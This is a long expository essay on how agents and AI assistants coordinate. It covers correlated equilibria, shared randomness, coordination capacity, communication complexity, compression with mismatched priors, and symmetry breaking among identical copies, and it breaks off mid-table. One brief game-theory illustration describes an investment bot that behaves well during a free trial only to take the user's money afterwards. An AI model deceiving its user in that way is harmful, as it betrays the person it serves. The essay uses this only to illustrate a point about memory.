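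A shared schedule can't replace communication, however. Celli and Gatti construct games in which one teammate, a "spy", sees the adversary's move but takes no action. In the depot example, the spy would be a lookout who sees which gate the thief picks. If the lookout can tell Ana and the drone, they catch the thief every time. With only a shared random draw, they catch the thief with probability $1/m$, and with separate draws, $1/m^2$. In randomly generated games, Celli and Gatti again found that the team lost very little by not communicating.

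Learning programs can learn to use a shared signal on their own. In *Multi-Agent Coordination in Adversarial Environments through Signal Mediated Strategies*, Cacciamani, Celli and colleagues (2021) gave each team a random signal at the start of every game and trained a neural network for each teammate that took the signal as an input. The signals had no meaning at first, so the teammates had to learn what to do on each one, in effect forming a convention. The teammates reached well-coordinated strategies in small games where earlier learning methods had failed. Cacciamani and colleagues also tested the method on a simple grid patrol.

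### When the parties want different things

Teammates who face a common adversary may still disagree about how to share the winnings. *Considering the Difference in Utility Functions of Team Players* (2025) shows that, in that case, a solution computed as if they had a common payoff can be unstable. Differing interests also make random signals useful when there is no adversary.

Suppose Ana's assistant and her colleague Ben's assistant both want the same meeting room for an hour, and each is loyal only to its own user. Each can give way or insist. The payoffs, with Ana's listed first, are those of the game that theorists call Chicken:

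| | Ben's assistant gives way | Ben's assistant insists |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana's assistant gives way** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **Ana's assistant insists** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

If both assistants give way, Ana and Ben split the hour. But if one assistant is certain to give way, the other does better by insisting. In each of the two equilibria without randomness, one assistant insists and the other gives way.

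The assistants could also randomise separately. If Ben's assistant gives way with probability $p$, Ana's expects $6p + 2(1-p)$ from giving way and $7p$ from insisting. These are equal at $p = 2/3$, so in the mixed equilibrium each gives way two thirds of the time, and sometimes both insist and get nothing. Each side's expected payoff is 4⅔.

A public coin flip could decide which assistant insists. The two would then never clash, and each would get $(7+2)/2 = 4.5$ on average. This is fairer than always favouring one side, but the average is slightly lower than when each assistant randomises separately, because with the coin they never split the hour.

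Suppose a mediator draws one of three outcomes with equal probability: both assistants give way, only Ana's insists, or only Ben's insists. The mediator tells each assistant only its own part. Would Ana's assistant follow the advice?

- If the advice is to insist, Ben's assistant must have received "give way". Insisting pays 7 and giving way pays 6.
- If the advice is to give way, Ben's assistant is equally likely to have received either instruction. Giving way pays $(6+2)/2 = 4$ on average and insisting pays $(7+0)/2 = 3.5$.

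Following the advice is best in both cases, and by symmetry the same holds for Ben's assistant. Each side expects $(6+7+2)/3 = 5$.

This is a correlated equilibrium, a concept that the game theorist Robert Aumann introduced in 1974. A distribution $\mu$ over joint actions is a correlated equilibrium if, for every player $i$, every action $u_i$ that the device may recommend and every alternative $u_i'$,

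$$\sum_{u_{-i}} \mu(u_i, u_{-i})\big[r_i(u_i, u_{-i}) - r_i(u_i', u_{-i})\big] \ge 0,$$

where $u_{-i}$ stands for the actions of the others and $r_i$ is player $i$'s own payoff.

Private advice works better than the public coin because each assistant stays unsure what the other has heard. After a public signal, both know the whole recommendation, so they will follow it only if it is an equilibrium in its own right, and splitting the hour is not. Under private advice, an assistant that hears "give way" can't tell whether insisting would win it the room or cause a clash, and the risk of a clash leads it to follow the advice. If the two compared their instructions before acting, the arrangement would stop working.

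The mediator can raise the expected payoff a little further by recommending that both give way with probability $q$ and splitting the remaining probability evenly between the two outcomes in which only one gives way. An assistant told to give way will comply as long as $6q + (1-q) \ge 7q$, so $q \le \tfrac12$. At $q = \tfrac12$, each side's expected payoff is 5.25.

| How the assistants choose | Expected payoff for each side |
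|---|---|
| A public coin picks who insists | 4.5 |
| Each mixes separately | 4⅔ |
| Private advice, three equally likely outcomes | 5 |
| Private advice, with $q = \tfrac12$ | 5.25 |
| Both always give way | 6 |

The last row is not an equilibrium of Chicken, but if both assistants cared about the sum of the payoffs, it would be the obvious plan and they would need no mediator. The advice therefore recovers only part of what Ana and Ben lose because their assistants have different interests.

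Correlated equilibrium can be the relevant concept even when no player deliberately randomizes. Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, treats a player's random strategy as a description of the other players' uncertainty about what that player will do. If the players are rational and differ in their beliefs only because they have different information, their behaviour must form a correlated equilibrium. That assumption about beliefs is strong, particularly for two programs from different developers.

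### When agents can't remember the plan

Shared randomness can help even agents with the same goal when their memory is limited. Bernstein, Hansen and Zilberstein (2005), in *Bounded Policy Iteration for Decentralized POMDPs*, looked for good joint policies for agents with a fixed amount of memory. Bernstein, Amato and colleagues (2009) developed the approach in *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*. In both papers, each agent is represented by a finite-state controller, a machine with a limited number of internal nodes. The current node determines the agent's action, possibly at random, and the observation that follows helps determine the next node. The shared randomness comes from a correlation device, another such machine that runs independently of the task. Every agent sees the device's current node at each step.

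In their example, a process has two states and two agents, who each choose A or B at every step. In the first state, AA earns $+R$ and moves the process to the second state. In the second, BB earns $+R$ and moves it back. Any other pair of actions earns $-R$ and leaves the state unchanged. The agents can't observe the state and have only one node each, so they can't remember their previous actions.

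If both agents always play A, they earn $R$ at most once and then lose $R$ at every step. If each tosses its own fair coin to choose between A and B, they choose the right pair a quarter of the time and average $-R/2$ per step. No other independent rule does better from both starting states. If a shared coin selects AA or BB, they are right half the time and average 0.

The averaging argument still holds in a sense. Among all possible sequences of shared coin tosses there is an excellent one: A, B, A, B and so on. Agents with no memory can't follow it, though, because they don't know which step they are on. If each agent has two nodes, it can alternate between A and B, and a pair that starts in the first state earns $R$ every time. With $R = 1$ and future rewards discounted by a factor of 0.9 per step, the totals from the first state are as follows:

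| Agents | Total reward |
|---|---|
| No memory, always A | −8 |
| No memory, separate coins | −5 |
| No memory, one shared fair coin | 0 |
| Two memory nodes each, no coin | 10 |

The device need not be random either. Its definition allows a machine that switches back and forth between two nodes. Agents without memory could earn the full 10 by watching it, because it tracks the step, which they cannot do themselves.

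Bernstein and colleagues prove that, for a given starting state, a team with larger but still finite controllers can always do at least as well without the device, but they leave open how much extra memory a team needs in general. In the example, two nodes per agent are enough.

Memory loss and missing correlation are closely related. *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (Berker, Tewolde and colleagues, 2024) treats a team as a single player who forgets. At the depot, that player would choose a gate for Ana and then forget it before choosing one for the drone. The price of uncorrelation is then what the player would gain by remembering. When interests differ, however, better memory can leave everyone worse off. In the paper's example, Alice is deciding whether to trust an investment bot that comes with a free trial. A bot that can't remember whether the trial is over behaves well,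 because cheating during the trial would end the relationship before it had access to the money. A bot with perfect memory would wait until the trial ended and then take the money, so Alice never signs up.

### What a loyal assistant faces

If "loyal" means that the assistant has exactly the same goals as Ana, the two have no differing interests. Interests do differ when her assistant deals with Ben's, or when it also serves its developer's interests. Whether the pair faces an opponent depends on the task. A guard with a drone has one, and so may a bidder in an auction or anyone competing with a reseller's bot. In tasks with an opponent, the pair should prepare secret shared randomness along with the plan, especially when a mismatch means total failure.

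Of these three cases, limited memory is the one that a pair with shared interests is most likely to meet in everyday life, and it mostly affects Ana. The assistant can store last month's agreement indefinitely, but she may have forgotten it by the time her train is cancelled. A note in her wallet with the word "North" on it would help more than a shared coin, because she would also have to remember how to read the coin.

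## How many bits a joint behaviour needs

The note in Ana's wallet is enough if she and her assistant should use North every time. It doesn't help if the better station depends on her suitcase, which only she knows about. The assistant then needs some information from her, and information theory puts a lower limit on how much.

The unit is the bit. If $X$ takes the value $x$ with probability $p(x)$, its entropy is

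$$H(X) = \sum_x p(x)\log\frac{1}{p(x)},$$

with logarithms to base 2 here and below. Entropy is the average number of bits it takes to report a value of $X$, over a long series of values, to a listener who knows the probabilities. Whether Ana has the suitcase has an entropy of 1 bit if both cases are equally likely, and 0.47 bits if she has it one time in ten. The mutual information of $X$ and $Y$,

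$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y),$$

is the average amount by which learning $Y$ reduces the uncertainty about $X$. It is zero exactly when $X$ and $Y$ are independent.

### What shared coins can't coordinate

In *Coordination Capacity*, Cuff, Permuter and Cover (2009) study which joint distributions of actions a group of agents can produce with a given amount of communication, whereas information theorists usually study how to deliver a message.

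Three agents in separate rooms who can't communicate but can all read the same time stamp can produce any joint distribution of actions. They use the time stamp to pick one complete plan at random, and each carries out its own part, like the teammates with the sealed envelopes. Cover and Permuter (2007), in *Capacity of Coordinated Actions*, a short forerunner of the longer paper, suggest that the agents could also observe "some celestial event". The limits on the CHSH game don't apply here, because each player in that game had to respond to a private input and these agents have none.

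The result changes completely once something outside the agents' control fixes one of the actions. Suppose Ana will go to whichever station suits her, so that her suitcase determines her action $X$. Without a message, the assistant's action $Y$ can depend only on the shared signal and on its own private coins. Both are independent of the suitcase, so

$$p(x, y) = p(x)\,p(y).$$

If the odds of a suitcase are fifty-fifty, Ana and the assistant choose the same station half the time, however many coins they share, because shared coins carry no information about what a person wants. In the suitcase version of the team problem, the best joint policy was worth 1.5 without information about Ana's intent and 2 when the assistant knew it. Only something that depends on her intent, such as a message or an action the assistant can see, can close that gap.

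### The price of a dependence

Cuff and colleagues work out how long the message has to be. They consider a long series of $n$ rounds, in each of which nature draws Ana's action from $p(x)$. After seeing all $n$ of her actions, she sends a single message of $nR$ bits, or $R$ bits per round, and the assistant then chooses its own $n$ actions. The pair can bring the frequencies of their joint actions as close as they like to $p(x)\,p(y \mid x)$ if

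$$R \ge I(X;Y),$$

and they can't if $R$ is smaller. The coordination capacity region is the set of all combinations of rate and joint behaviour that are achievable in this sense.

With two equally likely stations, an assistant needs 1 bit per round to match Ana every time, 0.53 bits to match her nine times out of ten, and 0.19 bits to match her three times out of four.

Avoiding someone is cheaper than matching them. Suppose there are $k$ jobs to do. Ana gets one of them at random, and the assistant should take a different one, with all the others equally likely. Knowing the assistant's job rules out one possibility for hers, so

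$$I(X;Y) = \log k - \log(k-1) = \log\frac{k}{k-1}.$$

For $k = 2$ this is 1 bit per round, because avoiding Ana's job means taking the only other one. It is 0.415 bits for $k = 4$ and 0.152 bits for $k = 10$.

Ana can send less than one bit per round by covering many rounds with one message. Suppose she knows her next ten jobs, each of which is one of four possible jobs. She and the assistant have agreed beforehand on a numbered list of 64 schedules, each with ten randomly picked jobs for the assistant. Ana finds a schedule that never clashes with hers and sends its number, which takes 6 bits. Any one schedule avoids clashes in all ten rounds with probability $(3/4)^{10}$, or about 5.6%, so the list contains a suitable one about 97.5% of the time. For $n$ rounds, the list needs roughly $(4/3)^n$ schedules, so sending a schedule's number takes about $n \log(4/3)$ bits, or 0.415 bits per round.

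A more obvious method is for the assistant to take job 1 unless Ana tells it she has that job. Even with the best compression, this takes 0.811 bits per round. That is more than necessary, because whenever the assistant has to switch jobs, it learns exactly which job Ana has, when it only needs to know one she doesn't have. The drawback of the list is that Ana must know her jobs in advance. If she learns them one at a time and the assistant has to act at once, she can't spread a bit over several rounds.

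Cover and Permuter describe a version with three players. Alice gets a random card from 1, 2 and 3, and Bob and Charlie must each choose a different one of the other two cards. If Alice can write only to Bob, and Bob only to Charlie, the minimum is $\log 3 \approx 1.585$ bits per round for Alice's message and $\log(3/2) \approx 0.585$ for Bob's.

If Alice writes to Bob and Charlie separately, she could tell each of them her card, using 1.585 bits per message. She can use fewer bits if the players have default cards. Bob takes card 2 and Charlie takes card 3, but if Alice has a player's default card, that player takes card 1 instead. This requires 0.918 bits per message, and the players can rotate the defaults to make every deal equally common. Cuff and colleagues reduce this to 0.891 bits per message, or $\log 3 - \log\varphi$, where $\varphi$ is the golden ratio. Alice first gives both players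 the same very rough hint about her card, worth about 0.04 bits, and they use it to set their defaults. Her two messages then total 1.78 bits. Cuff and colleagues prove that the total can't be less than 1.585 bits, but they don't determine the exact minimum.

An agent that receives no message can still take part in a joint behaviour. Suppose Ana sends a message to her assistant but not to Ben, who follows a schedule that everyone knows. The assistant can match Ben's schedule perfectly by ignoring Ana's message, or match Ana's intent perfectly by using it. It can't do both, because Ben's schedule is independent of her intent. If it compromises, matching one more closely means matching the other less closely.

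### Frequencies and unpredictability

All these rates are for what Cuff and colleagues call empirical coordination, which concerns only how often each combination of actions occurs. Common randomness doesn't help with it. Leaving the suitcase aside, suppose Ana and the assistant want to always meet, half the time at each station. They can agree to alternate between North and South, which gives exactly those frequencies without any coin flips. The general proof applies the earlier averaging argument to the expected gap between the actual and target frequencies.

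Strong coordination is more demanding because the entire sequence of joint actions must look like independent random draws from the target distribution, so that a statistician who saw all of it couldn't reliably tell the difference. Alternating between stations fails this test because the pattern is easy to spot. Agents need strong coordination mainly when an opponent is looking for patterns, as the thief at the depot might. Isolated agents need common randomness to achieve it, unless their actions are independent.

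How many shared bits do they need? The information theorist Aaron Wyner answered this for two agents with a quantity now known as Wyner's common information:

$$C(X;Y) = \min_{X - U - Y} I(X, Y; U).$$

$U$ stands for whatever the agents take from the shared signal. $X - U - Y$ means that $X$ and $Y$ are independent given $U$, so each agent can generate its own output from $U$ and private coin flips. The minimum is over all such $U$.

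If Ana and the assistant must both output the same fair coin flip, the signal must determine the whole outcome, and $C$ is 1 bit. If they must instead take different jobs, their private coins can determine part of the outcome. With four jobs and neither agent's job fixed in advance, the signal can give each agent two jobs to choose from, and each then tosses its own coin. There are 12 possible pairs of different jobs, and the signal narrows them to 4, so it carries $\log 12 - \log 4 \approx 1.585$ bits. For any even number of jobs $k$, the signal carries $2 - \log\frac{k}{k-1}$ bits, which is always below 2.

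Cuff and colleagues extend this to three agents who must take three different jobs. The shared signal now divides the jobs into three equal groups, and if $k$ is divisible by three the agents need

$$3\log 3 - \log\frac{k}{k-1} - \log\frac{k}{k-2}$$

shared bits per round. With three jobs this is $\log 6 \approx 2.58$ bits, because the signal has to specify the whole assignment. With many jobs it approaches $3\log 3 \approx 4.75$ bits and never exceeds it.

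The number of shared bits needed rises with the number of jobs, even though clashes between agents who choose privately become rarer. Three such agents choosing from 300 jobs duplicate one only about 1% of the time. But strong coordination forbids even rare clashes, because over a long enough sequence they would reveal that the agents were choosing separately. A team that can tolerate 1% duplication needs no shared bits.

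When nature fixes Ana's job and she can send a message, strong coordination makes coins and messages partly interchangeable. All figures in this table are bits per round:

| Number of jobs | Shortest message with ample shared coins | Shared coins needed for that | Shortest message without shared coins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.415 | 1.585 | 1.585 |
| 10 | 0.152 | 3.170 | 1.848 |
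| 100 | 0.014 | 6.629 | 1.986 |

Without shared random bits, the message has to supply the common randomness as well as the information about Ana's job. With four jobs, 1.585 shared random bits shorten the message by 1.17 bits. With enough shared random bits, the shortest message is the same length as the shortest message for empirical coordination. Cuff and colleagues conjectured that this holds in every network, and *Strong Coordination over Noisy Channels with Strictly Causal Encoding* (2018) still treats it as a conjecture.

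These figures describe the limit of very many rounds, and a person who gives an assistant a few instructions is far from that limit. For a fixed number of rounds $n$, Cervia, Oechtering and Skoglund (2021), in *(ε, n) Fixed-Length Strong Coordination Capacity*, show that closely approximating the target requires an extra rate that shrinks roughly like $1/\sqrt{n}$, so quadrupling the number of rounds roughly halves it.

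Kurri, Prabhakaran and Sarwate (2019), in *Coordination Through Shared Randomness*, study a case where only part of the group shares each random string. A coordinator shares one string with Ana and a different one with the assistant. If it broadcasts the XOR of the two, Ana and the assistant can each work out the other's string, so every broadcast bit gives them two bits of common randomness. Kurri and colleagues show that doing only this is not optimal in general, and that the best scheme converts part of the strings this way and uses the rest directly.

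### Checking that two copies match

Shared random bits can also shorten a single message. Suppose Ana's phone and the assistant's server each hold an $n$-bit copy of their agreement and need to check whether the copies are identical. Without randomness, the check takes exactly $n + 1$ bits of communication, enough to send the whole file and return the answer (Hatami, *COMP760, Summary of Lecture 3*).

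With private coins, about $\log n$ bits are enough if a small chance of error is acceptable. Bun (2019) describes the method in *Randomized Communication, Newman's Theorem*. The phone treats its file as a large number $x$, picks a random prime $p$ from the first $n^2$ primes, and sends $p$ and the remainder of $x$ divided by $p$. The server compares that remainder with the remainder of its own number $y$ divided by $p$. Identical files always pass. If the files differ, the test fails to detect this only when $p$ divides $x - y$. A number of that size has at most $n$ different prime factors, so the probability of error is at most $1/n$. For a file of a million bits, the message takes about 90 bits.

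If the phone and the server share a random string, the number of bits needed to compare their files no longer depends on the length of the file. Both use the string to select about half of the positions in the file, and the phone sends one bit to report whether the number of 1s in those positions is odd or even. If the files differ, the two results differ with probability ½. Twenty such tests take 20 bits and miss a difference with probability less than one in a million.

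| How they compare files of a million bits | Bits sent | Chance of missing a difference |
|---|---|---|
| No randomness | about 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Private coins | about 90 | at most one in a million |
| Shared coins | 20 | about one in a million |

Shared coins help here because the test has to work for every pair of files, including the worst one. They helped for the same reason when Ana judged plans by the less favourable case. This is consistent with the averaging argument, which assumes known probabilities.

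Newman (1991), in *Private vs. common random bits in communication complexity*, showed that the two kinds of coins are "essentially equal". In precise terms, any method that uses shared coins and errs with probability $\varepsilon$ can do without them if the sender adds $O(\log n + \log(1/\delta))$ bits and accepts an error of $\varepsilon + \delta$. (The $O$ means "at most a constant multiple of".) The proof, which Bun sets out, has three steps:

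1. Pick $t$ random strings and consider one pair of inputs. The probability that more than a fraction $\varepsilon + \delta$ of the strings lead to a wrong answer is at most $e^{-2\delta^2 t}$.
2. There are $2^{2n}$ pairs of inputs. If $t$ is a suitable multiple of $n/\delta^2$, the probability of failure for each pair is below $2^{-2n}$, so some list of $t$ strings works for all of them.
3. The two sides write this list into their method in advance. When they need a shared coin, the sender picks a string from the list privately and announces its number.

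For a million-bit file and $\delta = 0.01$, the number takes about 33 bits, so a prior agreement plus a short announcement can replace the shared coin. Sending these extra bits is acceptable for most purposes, but not when the message itself should be only a few bits long.

### Coins that almost match

Two devices might derive their "shared" randomness from separate readings of the same noisy source. *Communication with Imperfectly Shared Randomness* (Canonne, Guruswami and colleagues, 2014) models this by giving the sender a random string and the receiver a copy in which each bit has flipped independently with some small probability.

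Comparing two files still takes only a constant number of bits in this model, but the number rises sharply for other tasks. Canonne and colleagues prove that if a task takes $k$ bits with perfectly shared coins, it takes at most about $c^k$ bits with noisy ones, where the constant $c$ depends on the noise. For some tasks, this exponential growth is unavoidable. Newman's theorem gives a second upper bound of about $k + \log n$ bits, where $n$ is the input length, so the increase is large mainly when the inputs are very long.

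In a hard task described by Canonne and colleagues, the sender has marked a fraction $1/q$ of the items on a very long list, and the receiver has marked some items too. The two want to know whether their marks overlap a lot or only moderately. With perfect coins, they can shuffle the list in the same random way. The sender then gives the position of the first item it has marked, which takes about $\log q$ bits, and the receiver checks whether it has marked that item as well. Repeating this a few times is enough to tell a large overlap from a moderate one. With noisy coins, the two end up with different shuffles, so the position no longer refers to the same item. Canonne and colleagues show that any method then needs at least on the order of $\sqrt{q}$ bits.

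The two sides could first try to remove the mismatches between their coins. Witsenhausen proved that without communication they can't be sure of agreeing on even one random bit. With communication, the message must grow in proportion to the number of bits they want to agree on. If 5% of the bits have flipped, a message of about 29 bits is enough for them to agree on 100.

### Short instructions and different expectations

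People keep their instructions short by relying on context. *Ambiguity in language networks* (2014) reports an argument by Steven Piantadosi, Harry Tily and Edward Gibson that an efficient language has to rely on context in this way. If $M$ is the meaning and $C$ the context, a speaker has to supply only $H(M \mid C)$ bits, which is less than $H(M)$ whenever the context is informative. The shortest adequate expressions look ambiguous when taken out of context.

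In *Compression without a common prior*, Juba, Kalai and colleagues (2011) study unambiguous codes, in which each expression has the same meaning in every context. They prove that with a million possible meanings, any such code uses almost 19 bits for at least one meaning, even when both sides already know that meaning will be sent.

If speaker and listener assign exactly the same probabilities to the possible meanings, they can use a very short code in which the speaker says "$n$" to mean the $n$th most likely meaning. But if their rankings differ even slightly, the listener may misread every message. Huffman coding, a standard way to compress data, has the same weakness.

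Juba and colleagues therefore let the two sides differ by a limited factor. Ana assigns probability $p(m)$ to each meaning $m$ and the assistant assigns $q(m)$. Ana doesn't know $q$, but she knows that for every $m$

$$\frac{p(m)}{\alpha} \le q(m) \le \alpha\, p(m).$$

Both have the same dictionary, which lists the possible meanings of every expression. The assistant picks whichever listed meaning it considers most likely. Ana chooses the shortest expression for which her intended meaning $m$ is more than $\alpha^2$ times as probable, by her own estimate, as any other listed meaning $m'$. This guarantees success, because

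$$q(m) \ge \frac{p(m)}{\alpha} > \alpha\, p(m') \ge q(m').$$

Suppose Ana wants to write "get the early one". The phrase could refer to the early train, which she considers 80% likely to be what she would want, or to the early dentist's appointment, at 10%, so the ratio is 8. If $\alpha = 2$, she needs a ratio above 4, and the phrase is safe because, at worst, the assistant puts the train at 40% and the appointment at 20%. If $\alpha = 3$, she needs a ratio above 9. The assistant might now put the train at 27% and the appointment at 30%, and book the dentist, so Ana has to add the word "train".

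Juba and colleagues generate the dictionary from shared random bits, by giving every meaning a random string of each length. The average message is then at most

$$H(p) + 2\log\alpha + 2$$

bits long, so each doubling of $\alpha$ adds 2 bits to this limit. The dictionary doesn't require endless coins. A standard hashing formula can produce it from two random numbers, whose combined length grows only with the logarithm of the number of meanings. Once both sides have stored those numbers, the dictionary works like any other convention.

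The two sides' coins need not match perfectly either. Canonne and colleagues adapt the scheme to coins that sometimes differ, by having the sender use longer messages so that the receiver can correct for the mismatches. If 5% of the bits differ, messages become about 40% longer, apart from a constant. The problem looks harder without any shared randomness, and in the best methods they knew of, message length also depends on the number of possible meanings.

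*The Price of Uncertain Priors in Source Coding* (Braverman and Juba, 2018) shows that the extra $2\log\alpha$ bits are nearly unavoidable if the listener must never misunderstand. The proof uses a situation like this one. Ana wants one of 10,000 products, and the assistant has correctly narrowed the choice to 100, but she doesn't know which 100. If she knew the shortlist, she could identify the product with about 7 bits. Because she doesn't, she needs a description that works for every possible shortlist, which takes about 13 bits.

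The surcharge falls if Ana tolerates some mistakes. For an error probability $\varepsilon$, Braverman and Juba give a scheme that needs at most $H(p) + \log\alpha + \log(1/\varepsilon) + 1$ bits. With $\alpha = 64$, this limits the surcharge to 10 bits if one misunderstanding in eight is acceptable, compared with 14 bits for the scheme without errors. Two-way conversation also helps. If the assistant can interrupt as soon as it has understood, the surcharge is roughly the relative entropy

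$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_m p(m)\log\frac{p(m)}{q(m)},$$

which is never more than $\log\alpha$ and can be much less.

*Bayes-Sufficient Compression Is Not Enough* (2026) also uses relative entropy to study agents that send each other compressed messages instead of the full context. A receiver that predicts with $q$ when the right distribution is $p$ loses $D(p \,\|\, q)$ on top of the unavoidable entropy. Compression is worthwhile only if it saves more than the receiver loses from what the message leaves out and from misinterpreting the rest. By that standard, Ana's four-word instruction is too short if the assistant doesn't know that she takes trains.

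Ana will rarely know $\alpha$, but she can find a workable value by trial and error. Juba and colleagues suggest this for a computer that sends documents to an unfamiliar printer. The computer first sends a short message suited to a small $\alpha$. If a checksum shows that the printer has reconstructed the wrong document, the computer tries again with a larger $\alpha$. Ana can do the same if the assistant tells her its interpretation before it buys anything.

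Differences in expectations also add fewer bits per message as the sender and receiver communicate more. When many messages come from the same source, the receiver can estimate the sender's probabilities from those it has already decoded, and standard compression eventually works as well as if both sides had started with the same expectations. In the example behind Braverman and Juba's lower bound, one successful message is usually enough to reduce each later one to a few bits.

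## Dividing work between identical agents

In most of the examples so far, Ana and her assistant tried to make the same choice. When they had to take different jobs, both knew which of them was Ana. Copies of one program may have no such way to tell themselves apart.

Suppose Ana has one copy of her assistant on her home computer and another on her office computer. Both receive the cancellation notice, and this time there is only one station to leave from. If both copies buy a seat, she pays twice, and if neither does, she has no seat. They have to act before either can message the other.

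Game theorists call this the XOR game. Two players each choose one of two actions, and they score 1 if their choices differ and 0 if they match. If both copies have the same information and follow the same deterministic rule, they always match and score 0. If each buys with probability $p$, using its own coin, exactly one buys with probability

$$2p(1-p) \le \tfrac12,$$

and fair coins reach that limit.

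A coin flip that both copies can see doesn't by itself make them act differently. If their shared rule is to buy when the time stamp is even, either both buy or neither does. The time stamp helps only with a rule that already treats the copies differently, such as "the home copy buys when the time stamp is even, and the office copy buys when it is odd", but then "the home copy always buys" works just as well.

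This is consistent with the averaging argument. The best fixed plan, in which one copy buys and the other doesn't, scores 1, but it gives the copies different rules. If both must run the same rule, they can't use that plan, and private coins help because the two copies' coins can land differently.

Two methods do better than ½. Ana can assign a role beforehand, such as "the home copy buys", provided each copy knows where it is running. If there is time for one exchange of messages, each copy can instead draw a random number and send it to the other, and the copy with the higher number buys. Both copies then know both numbers, and each knows which number is its own. A single shared coin would give them the same information, with nothing to distinguish one copy from the other.

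| What the two copies have | Best chance that exactly one buys |
|---|---|
| One deterministic rule | 0 |
| One deterministic rule and a coin both can see | 0 |
| One rule and separate coins | ½ |
| One rule and separate $k$-bit draws they can compare | $1 - 2^{-k}$ |
| A role agreed beforehand | 1 |

With ten-bit draws, the copies tie less than once in a thousand times.

### Why talking isn't enough

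The computer scientist Dana Angluin showed in 1980 that, without coin flips or distinct names, the copies may be unable to settle who does what by discussing it. She studied how identical processors in a network can choose a leader, meaning that exactly one of them ends up in the "leader" state.

Itai and Rodeh, in *Symmetry Breaking in Distributed Networks*, retell her argument for four processors in a ring. Processors on opposite sides start in the same state. In every round they receive the same messages from their neighbours, so they send the same messages and move to the same new state. If one ever declares itself leader, the one opposite does so at the same moment. So the ring either ends up with two leaders or never finishes. Ana's copies would have the same trouble, because each would offer to buy, then each would withdraw, and so on.

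The argument holds only if the processors act at the same time. Boldi, Shammah and colleagues point out in *Symmetry Breaking in Anonymous Networks* that if only one processor acts at a time, two connected processors can choose a leader, because the timing already distinguishes them. The shape of the network also matters. Angluin's proof covers rings of composite length, and researchers later found a method for choosing a leader in rings of prime length when the processors take turns.

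Coin tosses remove the obstacle. In Itai and Rodeh's simplest method, each of the $a$ processors still in contention volunteers with probability $1/a$, and all of them count the volunteers. If there is exactly one, it becomes leader. If there are several, only they continue, and if there are none, all $a$ try again. When the processors know the size of the ring, this takes an average of 2 attempts for two processors and about 2.44 for a large ring. However, no method of this kind can guarantee a leader by a fixed deadline. Aspnes explains in *Leader election* that fixing all the coin tosses of such a method in advance would give a deterministic method, which Angluin ruled out.

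### A limit for more agents and more tasks

Now suppose $N$ agents must choose different targets from a list of $K$, without messages. They all sample independently from one distribution, in which target $k$ has probability $p_k$. The chance that all their choices differ is

$$P_{\text{div}} = N! \sum_{k_1 < \dots < k_N} p_{k_1} p_{k_2} \cdots p_{k_N}.$$

Which distribution makes this largest? Pick two targets $i$ and $j$ and hold all the other probabilities fixed. The expression then has the form $A + B(p_i + p_j) + C\,p_i p_j$, where $A$, $B$ and $C$ are not negative. Replacing $p_i$ and $p_j$ with their average leaves their sum unchanged and can only raise their product, so evening out the probabilities never hurts. The uniform distribution is therefore best. Under it, the second agent avoids the first agent's target with probability $1 - 1/K$, the third avoids both earlier targets with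 probability $1 - 2/K$, and so on:

$$P_{\text{div}} \le \prod_{n=1}^{N-1}\left(1 - \frac{n}{K}\right).$$

Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, prove this bound and note that it holds for every model, prompt and sampling temperature, as long as the agents share one distribution. It is the calculation behind the birthday problem. Two agents with two targets succeed at most half the time, three with three targets at most 22% of the time, and five with five at most 3.8%. Two agents with eight targets have a better chance, 87.5%. If they must clear all eight targets in four steps without a single collision, the limit is

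$$\tfrac78 \cdot \tfrac56 \cdot \tfrac34 \cdot \tfrac12 \approx 0.27.$$

That last figure assumes the agents keep choosing from the same distribution throughout. After the first step, agents that remember who took what have different histories, which they could use to divide the remaining work.

### Ranking agents by random draws

Training a team of agents as copies of a single neural network takes less data, so developers often do it. Patil, Malegaonkar and Christensen (2026) built the comparison of random draws into such a network in *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination*. In their design, Diamond Attention, every agent draws a number between 0 and 1 at each step and broadcasts it. Each agent then ignores teammates with lower numbers when it decides what to do, so the agent with the highest number considers only the tasks, while the agent with the lowest also considers every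 teammate. The copies can therefore act differently, even with the same weights, because they process different information.

In the two-player XOR game, ordinary shared networks scored 0 when each agent took its most probable action and 0.5 when the agents sampled. Diamond Attention scored 1.0 either way. With three players and three actions, the ordinary networks reached 0.22 by sampling, which is the limit derived above, and Diamond Attention again reached 1.0. When Patil and colleagues replaced the ranking with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network, the agents did no better than the ordinary networks. Noise alone gives each agent only private randomness, whereas with the ranking each agent also knows how its random draw compares with the others'.

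One other method, in which the agents act one after another in a fixed order, also scored 1.0. The fixed order is another form of role agreed beforehand, since somebody has to supply it.

The ranking was less useful when the agents could already be told apart by their surroundings. In a food-gathering task with agents in different places, the network did about as well without it. On a simplified version of StarCraft, agents with the ranking won 83% of the battles they had trained on, compared with 100% for the other methods. But when Patil and colleagues tested the agents on a larger battle without retraining, those with the ranking won 49.7% of the time, while the versions with dropout or no ranking never won.

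Diamond Attention has to learn how to use the ranks, and it did not learn this reliably. A network trained with two players and three actions scored 0 when a third player joined, which is worse than guessing. Training failed with five players, where random play would earn a reward only 3.8% of the time, so the network had little to learn from.

### What a role label adds

Yuan and colleagues tested the other remedy on language models. In their benchmark, DivvyBench, two agents have ten steps to clear eight targets, such as coloured balls on a table. Both choose at the same time and can't send messages. An agent collects a light ball only if the other reaches elsewhere, while a heavy ball needs both agents at once. Episodes have only light balls, only heavy balls, or four of each, with 150 episodes of each kind spread over three scenarios. Both agents ran the same model, Qwen3.5-35B, and their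 prompts differed only in a line that named one the Leader and the other the Follower.

The label alone didn't help, because "leader" identified an agent's role without specifying which balls it should take. When the model always produced its most probable output, the agents completed no light-ball episodes on the table, with or without the label. Both reached for the same ball, collided, revised their choice in the same way and collided again.

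A common alternative, known as theory of mind, is to have each agent predict its partner's next move and respond to that. These predictions were right only about 30% of the time when the balls were light. They were right more than 90% of the time when the balls were heavy, but the agents hardly needed them in that case.

The Theory of Scene prompt instead has each agent work out what each target requires. If a target needs both agents, they take the first such target on the list. If it needs exactly one, they divide the list by role. The table gives the percentage of episodes completed, with some randomness in the model's output:

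| Prompt | Light balls | Heavy balls | Mixed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reason about the scene, then act | 40.7 | 96.7 | 56.7 | 64.7 |
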